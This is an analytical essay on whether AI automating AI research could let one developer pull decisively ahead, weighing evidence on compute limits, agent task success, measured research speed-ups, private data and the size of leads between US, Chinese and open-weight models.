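One reply from people who expect an intelligence explosion is that more efficient software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. This argument works if researchers can learn what they need from models of a fixed size, but it is much weaker if the important experiments have to be near the scale of the newest model, because a developer tends to use its efficiency gains to make that model bigger or train it for longer.

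Another reply is that better researchers need fewer experiments. *TastyBench*, a project to measure research taste in language models, describes taste as a multiplier on compute, since a researcher with good taste picks the right experiment to run. If AI systems had much better taste than people, limited compute would slow research less, even with no new chips.

In one test, though, models had worse judgement than people about which project to pursue. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) compared models' judgements on 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals with the preferences of experienced researchers. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. *TASTE* estimated that humans agree 77% of the time. A model could be good at choosing the next experiment but poor at choosing the next project, and a company needs both skills.

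OpenAI's security problems in summer 2026 provide some indirect evidence about how scarce compute is. In August the company restricted where researchers could run its Astra model, and the compute allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59% in a week. Researchers used about 85% of the freed compute for experiments on other models. OpenAI evidently had plenty of experiments waiting for compute, as we would expect if compute were a bottleneck, but this doesn't show how valuable the extra experiments were.

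### What the measurements can show

Developers and outside groups have published measurements of how often AI systems complete research tasks, how much each researcher gets done with AI help, and how fast a developer's models improve overall.

The forecast of a runaway company depends on the overall pace of AI progress rising, and continuing to rise as the models improve. Coding speed and researchers' output can both increase a great deal without that happening. If coding takes half of a researcher's time, making it instantaneous can at most double the researcher's output, and only if the researcher can use the extra code. This is Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how much a process gains when one part of it is sped up. If better software accounts for half of the improvement in models and more compute for the rest, doubling the pace of all software research raises the overall pace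 by only 50%.

The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an example of this rule, in which Claude wrote so much code at Anthropic that human review became the bottleneck.

### How often agents succeed

OpenAI said in its September report that it had met its goal of building an automated research intern, a system that can carry out well-defined research under human direction, including some tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A second OpenAI report with the same main title, *Research acceleration* (2026), dated 18 November, gives less favourable figures. OpenAI's researchers hand tasks throughout the day to coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run programs by themselves, and the company estimated how many of these tasks the agents finished without human help. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks*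 (2026) reports how this changed for the longer tasks.

| Time the task would take a person | Completed unaided in March | Completed unaided in October |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

These are real tasks from a frontier developer, so they are better evidence about AI research than most benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems. But the comparison between March and October isn't controlled. The mix of tasks changed, and researchers may have become better at choosing what to delegate. They may also have started delegating harder work, which would hide some of the improvement.

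Whether a 46% success rate is useful depends on how long it takes to check the result. Suppose a task would take a researcher three hours. An agent that succeeds 46% of the time saves her about 83 minutes on average, before counting the time she spends on instructions and checking. If those take 15 minutes, she still saves more than an hour, but if they take an hour and a half, she loses time. Research code that fails in an obvious way is quick to check, while a subtle mistake in an experiment might waste weeks.

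Naam, a writer on technology, thinks the new data undermine the most aggressive forecasts. Many of these forecasts rely on time horizons, a measure popularised by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. An AI's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they take a human. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, METR found that Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR's tasks could measure. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark-based horizons with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, extrapolation from benchmarks gave the best models in September a horizon of 26.7 hours. That is 133 times Naam's central estimate for real work at OpenAI (about 12 minutes) and 177 times his estimate for Google (about 9 minutes).

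The gap is probably smaller than these ratios suggest. Some requests in real research are impossible or badly specified, and no agent would complete them. A few of these are enough to shorten a time horizon that requires 80% success. Naam is still right that benchmarks favour tidy problems with answers a computer can check. METR also has the opposite problem, because it is running out of tasks hard enough to test the strongest models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, concluded in November that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

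### How much more each researcher does

The median OpenAI researcher used more than $600 worth of AI agents a day in mid-August and $2,400 worth in October, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* reports about the same rate of growth. For each day of human work, agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days in August and 5.7 in October.

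Measures of research output have risen less evenly than these measures of input. Grendel1209 (2026), in *Grendel1209's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that lines of code per contributor at OpenAI have risen about eightfold, but the number of experiments per researcher has almost levelled off. In September, OpenAI had reported that experiments per researcher were at a record high, and had warned that part of the increase came from having more compute. If compute had become the limit, one would expect experiments to level off while code and agent use rose sharply. The plateau could also mean that researchers now run fewer, better experiments, in which case the count understates progress.

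Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, has studied how much research output rises when people produce more code. He observes that if the rest of the job is a strict bottleneck, even infinitely fast coding can increase code output only so much. Someone who used to spend half the day coding could at most double their output, because a full day of other work could use only twice as much code. An eightfold increase therefore rules out a strict bottleneck, unless people are producing a lot of code they don't need, which is quite likely when code takes almost no effort to write. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with his modelling. A commenter on his post described testing many more product ideas than before but finding good ones about as often.

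Asking people how much AI helps them is easier, but the answers are hard to trust. In OpenAI's November survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team for three months of access to frontier agents. Taken literally, that answer means each remaining person with agents was worth about 1.7 people without them. In its May review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) criticised similar evidence for its small sample, coarse questions and framing. It also cited its own earlier research showing that such answers can be badly calibrated.

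In a trial that METR published in July 2025, sixteen experienced open-source programmers worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well. METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Before starting, the programmers expected AI to reduce their time by 24%. Afterwards they believed it had reduced their time by 20%, but they had taken 19% longer with it.

That trial used the tools of early 2025. METR updated it with newer data in February 2026, and its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) also covers the update. Programmers from the original trial now took about 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and newly recruited programmers took about 4% less (15% less to 9% more). METR thought these savings were probably too low, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI and so declined to take part or held back the tasks where they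 expected it to help most. METR has since looked for other methods, such as automated analysis of the records that coding agents leave.

The slowdown of early 2025 is therefore a poor guide to the present. But the people who were slowed down felt 20% faster, so a company's impression of its own acceleration still needs to be checked against outside measurements.

### Whether progress itself has sped up

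The most direct measurement comes from METR staff who worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with access to internal data on benchmarks, compute, headcount and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR* (2026) describes the study's design. METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that the research group Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. The score grew 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

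Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR thought Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but called this very uncertain. If both central figures are right, AI alone made Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast.

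Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the report, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. METR could freely publish its overall conclusions and say which ones relied on redacted material.

Anthropic's own public estimate was a little lower. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the company said in August that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. In a private version of the same report, the company put its central estimate at just under a twofold speedup and said that more than twofold was plausible. Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. Separately, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D"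 section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's mid-July models had already crossed its early warning threshold for automated research.

Grendel1209 argues that OpenAI's November data should make people doubt METR's result. OpenAI's models are not far behind Anthropic's, so if AI had doubled the pace at Anthropic, OpenAI should show a similar gain. Instead, its number of experiments per researcher stayed flat. This is a fair reason to move somewhat towards the lower end of METR's range, but it isn't decisive, because each experiment may have become more useful.

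AI progress can also speed up for reasons that have little to do with AI doing research. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that AI ability rose faster on several measures from around the release of reasoning models in 2024, when AI was still doing little of the research. Most of those measures covered mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check and models are therefore easy to train with reinforcement learning. METR thought that causes other than AI had probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025, and its main estimate applies only to well-specified tasks.

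Pretraining loss is a measure of progress based on how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. It falls as models get better. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of it in November, and Kaplan (2026) responded with Anthropic's in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. The measure is useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but it misses everything added by later training, including reinforcement learning, and much recent progress has come from that later training.

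Even a perfect measurement of Anthropic's pace in 2026 would not be enough to determine r, because a company can double its pace once by giving its researchers good tools and then get no faster. Compounding would produce a series of increases, each from better models doing more of the research, and large enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. The increases would also have to remain after correcting for compute, which has been growing throughout.

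There are some signs that AI is playing a larger part in building better AI. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* tracks how much of the company's AI research and development Claude leads, meaning that Claude completes most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervises. That share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, although Claude itself supplied some of the ratings. OpenAI researchers sampled the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and credited them to people, but said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped to find key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra. Researchers can now use that better model to look for more insights.

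Based on the evidence, AI has probably already sped up AI research, perhaps by a factor of 1.3 to 2 at the company with the best data. It is unclear whether the speed-up will compound once people no longer do much of the work.

### Why compounding does not pick a winner

If AI research does compound, with an r of 1.2, the equation applies to any company whose AI can do the research, and more than one company is getting close. Anthropic and OpenAI both report rapid growth in the work their agents do, and Naam's estimates for real tasks at OpenAI and Google are only three minutes apart. As Tomasik objected, a developer slightly behind on the same curve would accelerate too and stay about as many months behind as before.

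Reaching full automation first could still matter a great deal. In the earlier example, full automation makes software research 16 times as fast. Starting from today's threefold yearly gain in efficiency, a company that got there three months before its rivals would make about three years' worth of software progress in those months, even with r at 0.8. A company like UberTool would have its best chance in this scenario. But the example assumes that compute doesn't limit progress and that the company goes from partial to full automation in a single step. Progress looks more gradual in OpenAI's task data, where success rates rose over seven months, and OpenAI still calls its agents' performance uneven. If several leaders automate the same parts at about the same time, each will speed up and none will gain much on the rest. One company would gain a large lead only if it had something the others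 lacked, such as spare compute, a much earlier start or data they could not get.

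## Whether private data gives a lasting advantage

Private data is a popular explanation for how one organisation might pull ahead of its rivals. Other companies can buy the same chips and hire away researchers, but they can't easily recreate years of private records. Tomasik thought training data mattered more than algorithms. He attributed much of Google's quality to its having so many users that even obscure searches and spelling mistakes appear in its logs. Private data affects the forecast only if it makes a model better at AI research and rivals can't find a good substitute.

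### What an organisation might hold alone

| Data | Example | What it mainly improves |
|---|---|---|
| Search logs and user behaviour | Which result people click after a search | The product that collected it |
| Records of people and agents doing work | A programmer accepting, rejecting or editing suggested code | General ability, if the developer may train on them |
| Expert-written training tasks | A hard chemistry problem with an automatic check of the answer | General ability |
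| Internal code and experiment results | Notes on training methods that failed | The developer's own AI research |
| Intercepted communications | Phone calls, messages and emails | Intelligence analysis, and perhaps some language skills |

Clicks and ratings reveal what people like, not how to solve a hard problem. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) estimated users' tastes from votes on Arena, a site where people compare models' answers. Sending each prompt to the model that the average user would prefer beat always using the most popular model 54% of the time. Accounting for the individual's tastes raised this to 65%, and telling one model what the user liked reached 68%. These figures, which come from a statistical model of users' preferences, suggest that personal data can make a product noticeably more pleasant, but data showing that someone likes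 short answers does not make a model better at designing a training run.

Business customers' data can also stay separate from the general model. In slides from 2024, the economist Andrei Hagiu gave the example of ChatGPT Enterprise, where a company's customised version improves as its employees use it, without improving the general model. The developer benefits through revenue, because the customer becomes less likely to leave. AI companies' contracts with businesses generally rule out training shared models on the customer's data, and no public evidence had emerged by July 2026 that AI companies were secretly breaking these terms.

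Internal data has fewer restrictions. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that a developer can continuously tune an internal system on proprietary data, let it read the company's code and allow it to launch training runs. This arrangement comes closest to the self-improving organisation, because the company can produce the data without outside users.

### The loop behind the claim

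An article published by the IMF (2025) describes the usual feedback loop, in which more data leads to better products, which attract more customers, who generate more data, while poorer competitors are shut out.

Economic theory suggests that challengers might not even try to compete. *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?* (Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues, 2025) describes a model of markets in which user data makes further innovation cheaper. In this model, if a small firm invents something better, the dominant firm can copy it at lower cost and regain its lead. Investors foresee this and don't fund the small firm, even if its technology is superior.

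The loop works only if people use the product for things it does badly, since otherwise their data will do little to improve it. The developer must also be free to train on that data, and the training must improve the product enough that users notice and switch to it. Rivals must also lack a source of data that is nearly as good.

Even then, the feedback between users and data may fade. Suppose data grows in proportion to users, and 1% more data lowers a model's error by 0.1%. The loop sustains itself if that improvement attracts another 1% of users, but if it attracts only 0.5%, the next round adds 0.25%, then 0.125%, and so on. An initial 1% advantage in users then levels off at about 2%.

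### What ten times more data buys

A model's error, for example in predicting the next word of a text, tends to fall as a power of the amount of training data D:

error = floor + k × D^(−α)

The floor is the error that would remain even with unlimited data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The constant k sets the scale, and the exponent α (alpha) determines how quickly extra data reduces the error. The exponent depends on the task and the kind of data, so the values in this table are only examples.

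| α | Error above the floor after a tenfold increase in data | Data needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 79% of its old level | 1,024 times as much |
| 0.2 | 63% | 32 times |
| 0.3 | 50% | 10 times |

At α = 0.1, ten times as much data removes about a fifth of the avoidable error. If a leader always has ten times as much data as its follower, and the follower's avoidable error starts at 1.00, the leader's starts at 0.79. Once both have a thousand times as much data as they started with, the follower's error is 0.50 and the leader's is 0.40. The leader is still ahead, but the gap has halved.

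Processing more data also takes more compute, so Tomasik's objection about limits on computing power applies here too.

A small difference in prediction error can still correspond to a useful difference in ability. The equation also describes only the effect of adding more data of the same kind, and the first large collection of a new kind may help much more. A developer with plenty of web text but few records of programmers at work could gain a lot from its first million such records.

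### Evidence from web search

Google holds about 90% of the global search market, and economists have long disputed how much of that share is due to data. Three recent studies of search provide some evidence for data network effects, the economists' name for the loop, though ICLE, a law and economics think tank sceptical of treating data as a barrier to entry, says the evidence for them is scant.

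The study by Klein and colleagues had the cleanest design. In April 2020, Cliqz, a small German search engine, kept its algorithm fixed and produced results for 5,000 queries using twelve different amounts of its user data, from 0.1% to 100%. More than 500 people then rated a sample of the results without knowing which search engine they came from. For popular queries, quality stopped improving once Cliqz used about 20% of its data, at which point it was similar to Google's. For rare queries, which made up 74% of the traffic, quality was much lower and was still rising at 100%.

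More data would therefore have helped Cliqz where it was weakest, though the experiment could not establish whether it would ever have caught up with Google. Shortly afterwards, Cliqz announced that it was closing.

In *Trade-offs in Leveraging External Data Capabilities*, Lei, Chen and Sen (2024) studied a company that used a leading search engine's autocomplete service to improve its own suggestions. The company removed the service for a random selection of users in an experiment covering more than two million people over 108 days. According to Klein and colleagues, clicks on search suggestions fell by 4.6%. These users lost the search engine's algorithm as well as its data, so losing the data alone would probably have reduced clicks by less.

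In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) used logs from Microsoft's Bing to follow 43,991 new queries for a year. They measured how often people clicked the top result as searches accumulated. Each doubling of searches raised the click rate by roughly the same amount. They estimate that giving Bing all of Google's data would raise its click rate only from 23.5% to 24.8%. They call this part of their work more speculative than the rest because it needs strong assumptions and extends results from new queries to popular ones.

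The same study tested whether quality attracts users. The researchers recruited 2,354 people, paid some Google users to try Bing, and reversed the order of Bing's results for part of that group. People noticed the results were worse, but Bing's share in that group fell by only about 3.4 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The data were consistent with a drop of up to 9 points. In a simulation of the whole market, sharing Google's data with Bing left Google's share at 88.9%. In the same simulation, correcting users' inattention and mistaken beliefs about quality, and removing the small effort of switching, raised Bing's share from 11% to 24%. Google's position seems to depend much more on habit and defaults than on its data.

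Klein and colleagues find more support for the data argument than Allcott and colleagues do, but the two results are consistent. Cliqz was tiny, so each extra record helped it a lot, while Bing already had so much data that more of it helped only a little. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have many users and are probably closer to Bing's position than to Cliqz's. If so, data could keep small newcomers out without giving any of the three a growing lead over the other two.

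AI customers may respond more to quality than people who search the web, which would make this link in the loop stronger for AI. For example, a programmer whose coding agent keeps failing loses hours of work and has a strong reason to switch.

Research on Amazon cited by Klein and colleagues similarly found that the company's forecasting models became more accurate as their data covered a longer period, though each extra year helped less than the one before. A new competitor would find it hard to acquire a long history of data quickly.

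### The owners of the largest datasets

If consumer data were decisive, whoever owned the most of it should have won easily. *I know when the Singularity will occur* predicted that Google would build the first self-improving AI, and named Microsoft and the US National Security Agency (NSA) as the other contenders. Someone starting with a billion dollars would be "15 years and about two-hundred and ninety-nine billion dollars behind Google", too far to catch up by 2030.

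The post chose a strong candidate in Google, which became one of the three leaders. But OpenAI and Anthropic also reached the frontier, even though OpenAI had no mass-market product before it released ChatGPT in November 2022 and Anthropic started in 2021 without a search engine, a social network or a phone business. The IMF article lists six companies that account for almost half of the world's internet traffic: Alphabet, Netflix, Meta, Apple, Amazon and Microsoft. Of these, only Alphabet, which owns Google, is among today's three leading developers.

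Investors also behaved differently from those in the economic model. They gave enormous sums to challengers that had far less user data than Google.

*Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?* (2026), a law article on generative AI, argues that regulators' concerns about control over data are "unjustified and overstated". The record since 2022 supports this for the kinds of data consumer companies already owned. That record is weaker evidence about the future, because the successful challengers now have large private collections of their own, with more useful material than search clicks.

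### Records of work, training tasks and failed experiments

Defenders of the data argument can reply that the valuable data has changed. Developers have mostly had access to the same public text, but only some see how people use AI at work. *Echo* (2026), a paper on training AI agents from users' corrections, argues that base models are becoming similar and that real use now provides the advantage. A deployed agent meets unusual requirements and company-specific rules that appear nowhere on the web. Learning from these improves the agent, which attracts more professional users. The Cliqz finding on rare queries gives this some support, since unusual requests were where extra data kept helping.

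Elon Musk's company SpaceX made the largest bet on this idea when it agreed to pay about $60 billion for Cursor, a code editor with AI built in. According to *马斯克亲口承认：全球只有3家拥有足够数据，自己不在其中* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻), Musk explained the purchase at an event in October by saying that building a decent superintelligence requires mastering programming, and that only OpenAI, Anthropic and Cursor had enough data to train for it, with Google perhaps counting as half. His companies already had X's posts, Tesla's driving data, SpaceX's engineering data and a very large computing cluster.

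According to the article, these code editor records are very useful because they show whether a programmer accepted, deleted or edited the AI's suggestion. Each record therefore contains a judgement on the AI's work and sometimes a corrected answer. Cursor reportedly trained on trillions of tokens (word fragments) of such data.

So far the results are modest. SpaceX and Cursor announced their partnership in April and released their first joint model, Grok 4.5, in July. *SpaceXAI and Cursor's first joint AI model could ship today* (Constantin, 2026) reported that they were aiming at Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Grok 4.5 solved 64.7% of the problems on the software engineering test SWE-Bench Pro, against 80.3% for Claude Fable 5. The Information's *Inside Musk's First Address to Cursor* reports that on the day SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor, Musk told Cursor's staff that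 SpaceX's AI unit had fallen behind competitors. A few months is too short for a fair test, but the data evidently did not bring SpaceX to the frontier quickly.

Musk had just paid a record price for Cursor, which gave him an incentive to call its data essential. The purchase also weakens the claim that rivals cannot get such data, since one with enough money bought it.

A buyer may not be able to use all the data it acquires or keep collecting as much. Cursor depended partly on other developers' models, and The Information's *OpenAI Pulls Its AI Models From SpaceX-Owned Cursor* reports that OpenAI decided to end its supply contract after SpaceX's purchase. If programmers switch to other tools to keep using those models, Cursor will collect fewer records. Confidentiality also limits what data a buyer can use. The Information's *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX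 for AI Training* describes an internal inquiry that began before the purchase was complete.

Developers use expert-written tasks in reinforcement-learning environments, which give a model a problem, a place to work on it and an automatic grader. The quality of the tasks matters as much as their number, so a developer with better tasks could beat one with more of them. Musk said that in Grok's training records he had seen correct answers marked wrong because the task was faulty, after which the model tried answers almost at random.

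The advantage from private data is unlikely to last without constant spending. Once a model solves a task every time, practising it teaches the model almost nothing, so the developer needs new and harder tasks. Rivals can hire chemists and programmers to write similar ones, so the main barrier to catching up is money.

Records of failed experiments are harder to buy. Suppose one idea in ten works and every test costs the same. A company that tries all ten pays for ten tests, but a rival that hears which idea worked pays for only one, even if it never sees the record of the other nine. That record therefore loses much of its value once the successes become known. It still helps in choosing the next experiments, and it could help train AI systems in the research judgement they still seem to lack.

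OpenAI's agents now work far more hours than its staff do, so the company is producing research records very quickly. Anthropic's and Google's agents produce them too. These records probably widen the lead of all three companies over newcomers, but they would favour one of the three only if its records were much better or it learned much more from them.

### What an intelligence agency's data would add

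An intelligence agency may hold calls, messages and emails that no company can obtain. Agencies already have reasons to use AI on this material, for example to translate it or find links between people, but the data looks much less valuable for training a general model.

Most private conversation is about everyday life, and a model trained on the public web has already seen much similar language. Intercepts could help with rare dialects, slang and poor-quality speech, but they contain few worked solutions to hard problems, and nobody has marked the answers right or wrong. Even if intercepts doubled the usable text and were as informative as the rest, the avoidable error would fall by only about 7% at α = 0.1. Encryption also hides the content of many messages, leaving the agency with only records of who contacted whom and when.

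US agencies must also follow legal rules, known as minimisation procedures, that restrict how they keep and share information about Americans collected during foreign surveillance. An agency can delete a recording from a database when the rules require it, but removing what a model has learned from that recording is much harder. Analysts might also extract one person's messages from a model that had memorised them. Governments could change the rules or interpret them loosely in an emergency, and some countries have weaker rules.

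Secrecy makes the data harder to use. A model trained on classified material could reveal it, so an agency would have to restrict access to people with the right clearances. The agency would then lose the corrections that a commercial developer gets from millions of outside users. Agencies also divide secrets among separate groups, and training one model on all of them would undermine that separation.

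For an agency building a general model, the most useful material to intercept would be the code and experiment results of the leading AI companies. The agency's advantage would then come from theft rather than from years of stored phone calls, and it would start out behind the companies it was copying.

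## How far ahead the leading developer is

If one company had begun to pull ahead of the others, its lead over the second-best company would be growing. Outsiders can check this roughly, because several groups test each important model soon after its release. Their results vary, partly because they measure different things and the tests keep changing.

### Measuring a lead

Most groups combine many benchmarks into one index. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) treats models like students sitting an exam. It assumes that each model has an ability, that each task has a difficulty, and that success depends only on the difference:

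odds of success = e^(ability − difficulty)

CAISI estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty by finding the values that best fit the test results. On the scale that CAISI (2026) published in May, 200 extra points roughly triple a model's odds of solving a task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. If DeepSeek's model solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time.

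The gap between two models' METR time horizons can be converted into a lead in months if the growth rate of time horizons is known. If they double every four months, a model with a 16-hour horizon is four months ahead of one with an 8-hour horizon. This method can't rank the strongest models of late 2026, which are near or beyond the limit of what METR's tasks can measure.

The calendar lead can also be measured directly, by timing how long a rival takes to match a given score. The result can differ a lot from the gap in points. The Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, and it scored 151.4 on Epoch AI's index, where GPT-5 scores 150. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed Kimi's score five months earlier. The leader when Kimi was released was OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, at 157.9, but three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 161.3. The gap in points between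 Moonshot and the leader grew from 6.5 to 9.9, while the calendar lead stayed at five months.

A developer's lead in time is the better guide to how long rivals would need to catch up, but the gap in capability matters more for what only the leader can do.

### How much depends on the test

On 3 September, Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 five points ahead of OpenAI's new model. Artificial Analysis (2026) released a new version of its index the next day and another soon afterwards. The two models then tied at 53, according to the newsletter The Code, so a change in the tests had erased Anthropic's lead within days.

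The choice of tests matters even more for weaker models. GPT-6 Astra led GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, by 9 points in that September version and by 25 points in the October version from Artificial Analysis.

The October figure is probably the better one, because the new index uses harder tests and about 60% of it relies on private questions or answers, which developers can't easily train on. When tests are too easy, every good model gets nearly full marks, so the scores don't show the gap. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), Z.ai's earlier model scored 98.6% on one set of competition mathematics problems and GPT-5.5 scored 100%, but on a private test of rewriting programs in another language, they scored 42% and 78%.

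Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own research. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on Epoch's index, but Fable scored 17 points higher on these tasks when graded by hand. Neither met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. If AI research resembles Epoch's work, Anthropic's public models may be further ahead of OpenAI's than the index suggests.

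### From the first company to the second

GPT-4 stayed at the top of Epoch's index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Between February 2024 and June 2026, 17 other models held first place for a median of about seven weeks, and none held it for 100 days.

The top company changed much less often than the top model. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days before OpenAI's o1 replaced it and led for another 98. By Epoch's scores, OpenAI was ahead from September 2024 to June 2026, except for two spells of about three weeks when Google led. Epoch counts even a tiny increase in the score as a change of leader, so some of these leads were within the margin of error.

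For the forecast, a more useful number is how long another company took to match the leader's score. Epoch's scores and release dates give these delays:

| Leading model | Released | Matched by | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | Claude 3 Opus (Anthropic) | 352 days |
| o1 (OpenAI) | December 2024 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 98 days |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 103 days |
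| GPT-5.2 Pro (OpenAI) | December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 56 days |
| GPT-5.4 Pro (OpenAI) | March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 84 days |

No later model has led for nearly as long as GPT-4 did. Since late 2024, leads have lasted two to three and a half months, and if anything they have shortened.

Much of the recent change comes from Anthropic. In August 2025 its best model was 5.7 points behind GPT-5. By June 2026 Claude Fable 5 was 0.3 points behind OpenAI's best, a gap too small to distinguish from a tie. METR found that Anthropic's progress nearly doubled in speed after October 2025, but part of that speedup was a follower catching up. If a company kept improving at that rate after passing everyone else, that would be much better evidence for a runaway leader.

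Artificial Analysis has ranked Anthropic first more often. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 takes the top spot on Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reported that Opus 4.6 took first place from GPT-5.2 in February 2026. Anthropic also led the index in October, by one point. Epoch reversed the order in early September, when Lee gave GPT-6 Astra 166 points and Fable 5.1 164. Since these two careful indices disagree about who is first, the lead is probably smaller than their errors.

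A single release can quickly change a developer's position, as Google's recent results show. On 27 October, its best model on the Artificial Analysis index was 8 points behind the leader. Three weeks later, Artificial Analysis gave Gemini 4 Carbon 60 points, three more than GPT-6 Astra had in October and about two fewer than OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra. Google had passed GPT-6 Astra within eleven weeks of its release in early September.

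The best public model of late 2026 is probably between a few weeks and three months ahead of the second-placed company's. That lead is too short to suggest that any developer is out of its rivals' reach, though it would matter much more if progress suddenly became several times faster.

### Chinese and open-weight models

The gap between countries and the gap between closed and open-weight models are nearly the same gap, because Chinese companies make most of the best open-weight models. Epoch AI and CAISI have compared American models with Chinese ones. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, compared closed models with open-weight ones on Epoch's index. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) made the same comparison for hacking ability in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

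| Gap | Source | Earlier estimate | Latest estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| US to China, overall | Epoch AI; CAISI | 7 months on average, 2023 to 2025 | 8 months in May 2026, 6 months in July |
| Closed to open-weight, overall | Edwards and Emberson | 3 months in October 2025 | 4 months, January to May 2026 |
| Closed to open-weight, hacking | AISI | 6 to 10 months for most of 2025 | 4 to 7 months in July 2026 |

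The gap between the two countries has varied widely around these averages, from 4 to 14 months by Epoch's measure. CAISI's figures for 2026 also come from two different models. It found DeepSeek V4 Pro about level with GPT-5, which was eight months older, and GLM-5.2 about level with GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

The gap between open-weight models and the leading closed models seems to have narrowed over the two years to December 2025, when AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* put it at four to eight months. Since then, the gap measured in months has been fairly stable, widening slightly on Epoch's index and narrowing in hacking.

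On the Artificial Analysis index in October, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 12 points behind the leading model, compared with a gap of 3 points under the index's previous tests. Moonshot had not yet released Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights, and the best models that people could already download were 26 points behind. On a test of scientific research tasks that agents carry out on a computer, GPT-6 Astra passed 63%, Kimi K3.1 Pro 34% and the best downloadable model 13%. If those tasks resemble AI research, a developer that relied on open-weight models would find the AI agents doing its research far less useful than OpenAI's.

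Several widely quoted figures make the US lead look much smaller. Stanford HAI concluded in April that the gap between top American and Chinese models had "closed almost completely", and The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) puts the remaining gap at 2.7%. It was between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points in May 2023. Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate for June was 6%, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published in the state-run newspaper China Daily, put the gap at around 3%.

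A 3% gap in benchmark scores can mean half a year of progress. If Chinese and American models both get most questions right, the overall score is a poor measure of how they differ on the harder ones. Developers also choose which results to publish. On the benchmarks DeepSeek reported, its V4 Pro model looked about two months behind the American models. CAISI, which chose its own tests before seeing any results, found a gap of eight months.

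Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced in July, had an even bigger split in its results. It beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published and Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). The British and American institutes jointly tested its hacking ability for *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). It scored 32.2%, while the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026). Hacking is only one skill, and Moonshot may not have trained for it much, but the result is hard to reconcile with a gap of a few per cent.

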